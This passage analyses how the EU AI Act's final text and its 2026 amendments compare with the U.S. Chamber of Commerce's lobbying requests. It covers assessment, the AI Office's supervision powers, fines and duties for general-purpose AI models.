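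The exception is biometrics, where the final law goes somewhat further than the draft. It covers systems that sort people by biometric traits or read their emotions, as well as remote identification. A provider can still check such a system itself if it has fully applied official European standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

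The Chamber also asked the Commission to build on existing assessment schemes. For AI in regulated products, the 2024 law made the AI check part of the product's usual assessment, much as the 2021 proposal had. The 2026 amendments let assessors already approved under a product law check AI straight away if they meet certain conditions. These assessors have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

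The amendments also clarify that a manufacturer does not have to use an outside assessor just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law allows self-assessment based on official standards, the manufacturer can still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The Chamber wanted certification to be voluntary, but a high-risk system must pass some form of assessment before sale.

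### National regulators and the Board

The Chamber feared that companies would face contradictory readings of the same law, because each of the 27 member states could appoint several authorities. It pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which national authorities had given conflicting guidance. The GDPR lets a company deal mainly with one lead authority for its cross-border work, but the draft AI Act had no equivalent.

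The Chamber overstated the problem when it claimed that the draft did not require authorities to coordinate. The proposed Board was meant partly for coordination, and the Commission could settle disputes over national bans. But the Board could only advise, and the Chamber wanted the Board's opinions to bind national authorities.

The 2024 law did not grant this. The Board has one representative from each member state and issues opinions and recommendations, which authorities may decline to follow. The Commission makes binding decisions on disputes. For example, if the French authority takes a system off the market and the German authority objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the French measure was justified. If it was, the other member states must take appropriate action too. If not, France must withdraw the measure.

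Each country must also name a single point of contact. If a type of high-risk system presents a serious risk in at least two countries, authorities can propose joint investigations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, supports these investigations.

The Chamber also asked for supervision to be divided by subject matter, and the law does this. Product regulators handle AI in products, financial supervisors handle much of the AI in financial services, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies handle police and border systems. Most of this arrangement was already in the 2021 proposal the Chamber was commenting on.

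### The AI Office takes over some supervision

The 2024 law gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments rewrote Article 75 to make the Office the only supervisor of these systems and to include cases where one company makes the model and another in the same group makes the system. They also gave the Office supervision of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

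A company that sells a chatbot running on its own language model will now deal with the AI Office throughout the EU. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model will still deal with national authorities, as will an employer that uses the chatbot. National authorities will also keep supervising some systems that run on the provider's own model, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

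For the companies it covers, this arrangement is close to the single supervisor the Chamber wanted in 2021, except that the Commission holds the power instead of the Board. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

The AI Office can demand data sets and source code under the same conditions as a national authority. It can make a simple request, which a company may decline, or issue a formal decision, which carries fines for wrong or incomplete answers. It can also order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it.

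A new Article 75a sets out how the Office carries out inspections. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records and data, question staff, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. National authorities already had inspection powers under general EU product law, so the main change is who uses them. The Chamber had asked for a strict ban on reproducing sensitive material, but the article expressly lets officials take copies.

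If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the inspectors, with police support if necessary. If national law requires a court's permission, the judge can refuse measures that are arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

Before the AI Office finds that a company has violated the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it plans to do. The company can see the case file, except for confidential and internal documents, and can offer commitments that end the case if the Office accepts them. The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

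## Transatlantic trade, fines and general-purpose AI

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It can also apply to a firm that sells nothing there if people in the EU use its system's output. American companies therefore wanted the Act to fit with the rules they faced at home and to limit what a mistake in Europe could cost them.

### Trade and technical standards

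The trade section of the 2021 comments is mild. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of "unnecessary regulatory divergences" but did not accuse the EU of targeting American firms. It asked that standards and conformity assessments respect World Trade Organization obligations. Its main concrete request was that EU and national authorities be required to hold talks with partners such as the United States, with the aim of making AI rules compatible and developing a shared way to analyse the rules' economic effects.

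The final law does a little of this. Article 66 gives the Board the tasks of contributing to cooperation with authorities outside the EU and advising the Commission on international AI matters. The 2021 draft gave the Board no international tasks. But the article does not mention the United States or require national authorities to talk to their counterparts abroad.

Under recital 7 of the adopted Act, the high-risk rules should be non-discriminatory and "in line with the Union's international trade commitments". The Commission's draft already had almost the same sentence, so the wording did not come from the Chamber's comments.

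Standards matter more in practice, because the law presumes that a company following the official European standards meets the requirements they cover. If those standards differ from the ones used elsewhere, an exporter may have to do its testing and paperwork twice. Under Article 40(3), the people who write the standards are to strengthen global cooperation and take into account existing international standards that are consistent with EU values, rights and interests.

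Article 39 lets assessors outside the EU check AI systems for sale there, but only if the EU has concluded an agreement with their country that covers this work. They must also meet the conditions for European assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Ohio could check an American manufacturer's facial recognition system, but it would have to check it against EU rather than American requirements.

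The 2021 draft contained a shorter version of Article 39. The European Commission's *Article 39* page shows the 2024 wording still in place after the 2026 amendments. Under Recital 127 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

The Chamber had also placed some hope in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which the two sides launched in June 2021 as a forum for ministers. The council produced a joint roadmap on AI risk management in December 2022 and later a shared list of AI terms, neither of which bound the EU's legislators. The ministers held their sixth meeting in April 2024 and did not meet again before the US administration changed in January 2025.

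The U.S. government asked for more than the Chamber had. In its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, an informal diplomatic paper from October 2022, it asked that like-minded countries take part in at least the Board's stakeholder sub-group and that EU standards bodies be free to adopt American standards, in whole or in part. It also objected to two phrases in the Council's draft, one about strengthening the EU's "digital sovereignty" through standards and one about involving "relevant European stakeholders". The final Article 40 has neither phrase and refers to "all relevant stakeholders", but the United States did not get a seat on the Board.

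### Fines

The Chamber wanted the EU to base fines on a company's EU revenue. It argued that fines based on worldwide revenue would be out of proportion to a company's European business and to any harm it had done in Europe.

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022) lists the three maximum fines in the 2021 proposal. The maximum was €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for using a banned system or breaking the data quality rules. It was €20 million or 4 percent for most other violations, and €10 million or 2 percent for giving regulators wrong or incomplete information. For companies, the higher of the two figures applied.

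The Parliament wanted to raise the top fine to €40 million or 7 percent. The final Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, keeps the 7 percent but lowers the fixed amount to €35 million. It cuts the maximum for most other violations to €15 million or 3 percent, and for supplying wrong information to €7.5 million or 1 percent. Violations of the data quality rules moved from the top tier to the middle one.

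Take a company with €100 billion in worldwide turnover, of which €20 billion comes from the EU. Its maximum fines would be:

| Violation | 2021 draft | 2021 rates applied to EU revenue | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | €6 billion | €1.2 billion | €7 billion |
| Data quality | €6 billion | €1.2 billion | €3 billion |
| Most other duties | €4 billion | €0.8 billion | €3 billion |
| Wrong information to regulators | €2 billion | €0.4 billion | €1 billion |

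The top rate for fines rose while the others fell, and the maximum fine for poor data quality halved. The law did not adopt the Chamber's method, which would have cut every maximum fine for this company by 80 percent.

The Chamber's argument is strongest for a large company with little European business. If the same company earned only €100 million a year in the EU, a 3 percent fine could still reach €3 billion, or thirty times its yearly European revenue. But under the Chamber's method, 3 percent would come to €3 million, and even the fixed maximum of €15 million might be too small to deter a company of that size from breaking the law.

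These figures are maximums. Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider the gravity of the violation, the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the company's market share and any fines it has already received for the same conduct. A violation that did little harm in Europe should therefore lead to a much smaller fine, although the law does not guarantee this.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A firm with €10 million in turnover faces a maximum of €700,000 for a banned use, not €35 million. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the small-business limits, except in fines for banned uses.

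The same amendments let the AI Office fine the companies it supervises, again based on their worldwide turnover. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover on companies that refuse an inspection or ignore an order. For the company in the table, the limit would be about €14 million a day. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines.

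A separate provision, *Article 101* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent violations. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

### Who answers for a general-purpose tool

The Chamber's only request on general-purpose AI in 2021 was that a user who turns such a tool into a high-risk system be responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements.

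If a retailer set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the Chamber's rule would require the retailer to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and assess the system's compliance. This makes sense partly because the retailer chose the purpose, and the chatbot's developer may not know about it. But the retailer has never seen the training data and cannot retrain the model, so it would struggle to meet some of the requirements without the developer's help.

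In its general approach of December 2022, the Council instead proposed that developers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes should meet many of the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them. A developer could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

BusinessEurope (2022), the confederation of national business federations, had complained a few days earlier that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach. The U.S. Government had argued in October that compliance would sometimes be impossible, because developers often can't see how customers use their systems.

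The Chamber took up the issue again on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In a letter to the American and European heads of the Trade and Technology Council, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) opposed putting high-risk requirements on "all" general-purpose systems and asked the EU to return to the draft's focus on specific uses. This concern about the EU Council's text was reasonable, since almost any general-purpose tool could have some high-risk use, but the letter did not mention that developers could opt out.

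The letter also opposed a broad ban on biometric identification by private companies and a ban on exporting AI systems that are illegal in the EU. Neither ban is in the final law, though private companies' remote identification systems can still count as high-risk.

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The proposal would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, document the model and register it. If the model generated text or images, they would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

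Torres and Helzer (2023) responded for the Chamber about two weeks later. They again criticised "applying high-risk requirements to all" general-purpose systems, which the Parliament had not proposed. Some of the new duties did resemble the high-risk requirements, so the Chamber had grounds to object, but Torres and Helzer did not discuss how the two differed.

Negotiators did not settle who should be responsible for general-purpose AI until late in the trilogues. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that foundation model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final law instead splits responsibility between the company that chooses a high-risk use and the company that develops the model.

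Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company, such as a retailer, that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of that system and takes on all the provider's duties. This is almost exactly what the Chamber asked for in 2021.

The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the retailer. The 2026 amendments specify that this can include providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A provider that does not cooperate now risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. However, the provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly said that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A retailer that did so anyway would have all of the duties but no right to this help, so it would probably do better to choose another product.

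The final law also has a chapter on general-purpose models, whose duties apply whatever customers do with the model. Developers must:

- write technical documentation;
- give useful information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The law treats the most powerful models as posing "systemic risk" and places further duties on their developers. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test it for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The chapter has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

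Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties, though not if their model poses systemic risk.

The Chamber had wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI and leave general-purpose technology alone. The Act adopted the rule the Chamber wanted on who is responsible for a high-risk use, but it also regulates the underlying models.

### From Brussels to Congress

The Chamber also lobbied Washington about the Act. Its comments to the Biden administration, *FINAL Chamber Comments EUAI Act Administration* (Chorlins, 2023), were published on 13 September 2023, during the trilogues.

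After the political agreement in December 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) said that the Act did not balance risk and innovation sensibly and "may open the door to discriminate against U.S. firms". It did not say which provisions it meant. In September 2024 it responded to the Commission's consultation on general-purpose AI in Chorlins (2024), *FINAL USCC EU GPAI COP Comments*.

By 2025 the Chamber's tone was much harsher. In 2021 it had commended the Commission for its risk-based framework and tried to improve the draft Act. In the Chamber's written testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee on 21 May 2025, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) called the Act risk-based "in name only" and said that Europe's approach had "failed from the outset". The Chamber was now asking American politicians to resist the finished law and discourage other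 governments from copying it.

Parts of the testimony were out of date. Heather reused passages from Torres and Helzer's article, changing some of the wording from what "could" happen to what "will" happen. One of these was the warning about high-risk requirements for all general-purpose systems, which the 2024 law does not impose. A chatbot that helps people write emails does not become high-risk because someone else could use it to rank job applicants, and the duties on its underlying model come from a different chapter of the law.

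The testimony also repeated the claim that the Act labels "entire sectors" as high-risk, although Annex III lists particular uses within each area. It said the EU was proposing to ban certain practices, but the bans had applied since 2 February 2025.

Heather was right that the Act has no procedure for recognising another country's AI law as equivalent. Under Article 39, the EU can recognise foreign assessors, but a company that follows American rules still has to follow the EU's. An equivalence procedure would have done little for American companies in 2025, because Congress had not passed a comparable law for the EU to recognise.

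The claim of discrimination is harder to judge. Heather pointed out that companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but this rule applies equally to companies from Japan or Canada, and it gives regulators someone in the EU to deal with. Heather also worried that exceptions for small firms would favour European companies, but the exceptions depend on size, so an American start-up can use them too.

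The rules on general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, because they develop many more of these models than European companies do. Heather cited a count of 40 leading models from the United States in 2024 and three from Europe. The count shows that the burden is unequal, but not that the EU designed the rules to make it so.

Much of the testimony concerned a draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Heather feared that the code would become the standard for judging everyone and that it required more disclosure than the Act itself. These objections were more current because the code was still unfinished.

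### Who else asked for the same things

Several other organisations made requests like the Chamber's. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a Brussels association of technology companies, published its first response four days after the Chamber's. DOT Europe (2021), which represents large internet companies, followed in September.

| Subject | The Chamber's request | Similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Leave out ordinary statistical and optimisation software | DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe wanted a narrower definition; so did the US Government; BusinessEurope praised the Council's version |
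| High-risk category | Narrow it | All four, in different ways |
| Data quality | Drop "complete" and "free of errors" | DIGITALEUROPE called the standard almost impossible to meet; DOT Europe called the data rules impractical |
| General-purpose tools | Put the duties on whoever creates the high-risk use | The US Government wanted separate responsibilities for developers and users; DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe wanted clearer roles in the supply chain |
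| Source code | Keep it from regulators | DIGITALEUROPE wanted access only as a last resort; the US Government wanted clear criteria and a right to object |
| Fines | Base them on EU revenue | DIGITALEUROPE wanted them in line with laws such as the GDPR, which uses worldwide turnover |

This overlap makes it hard to attribute any particular change to the Chamber. DOT Europe's members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and large companies often belong to several associations. If legislators narrowed the definition of AI at the request of business, the request could have come from any of these groups or from the companies themselves.

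Source code is a more useful case because the requests differed. The Chamber wanted regulators to have no access to it, while DIGITALEUROPE accepted access as an "absolute last-case resort". The law allows access as a last resort, which is closer to DIGITALEUROPE's request than to the Chamber's, though that doesn't prove DIGITALEUROPE persuaded anyone.

The US government could put its views directly to the Commission and the member states, and some later changes were consistent with its October 2022 paper. In that paper, it complained that the definition of AI still covered systems built from hand-written rules. In December, the Council added a recital excluding systems that only follow such rules. The timing suggests that the paper may have had some influence, but the member states had been working on the definition for more than a year, and business groups had also pressed them to narrow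 it.

The draft Act exempted foreign authorities that used AI under international "agreements" on law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The U.S. Government objected that much police cooperation happens without a formal agreement, and that the exemption left out other work, such as border management. The final Article 2(4) covers "international cooperation or agreements", which meets only the first objection. Few companies had much reason to ask for this change, so American diplomacy is a plausible cause.

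The Chamber might have influenced the EU through Washington, since its 2021 comments and the US paper share several concerns. But American officials could have heard the same concerns from many companies, and the comments contained no draft amendments whose distinctive wording could be traced in the paper or the final law. The Chamber's March 2023 letter and September 2023 comments came after the US paper, so they cannot have shaped its requests.
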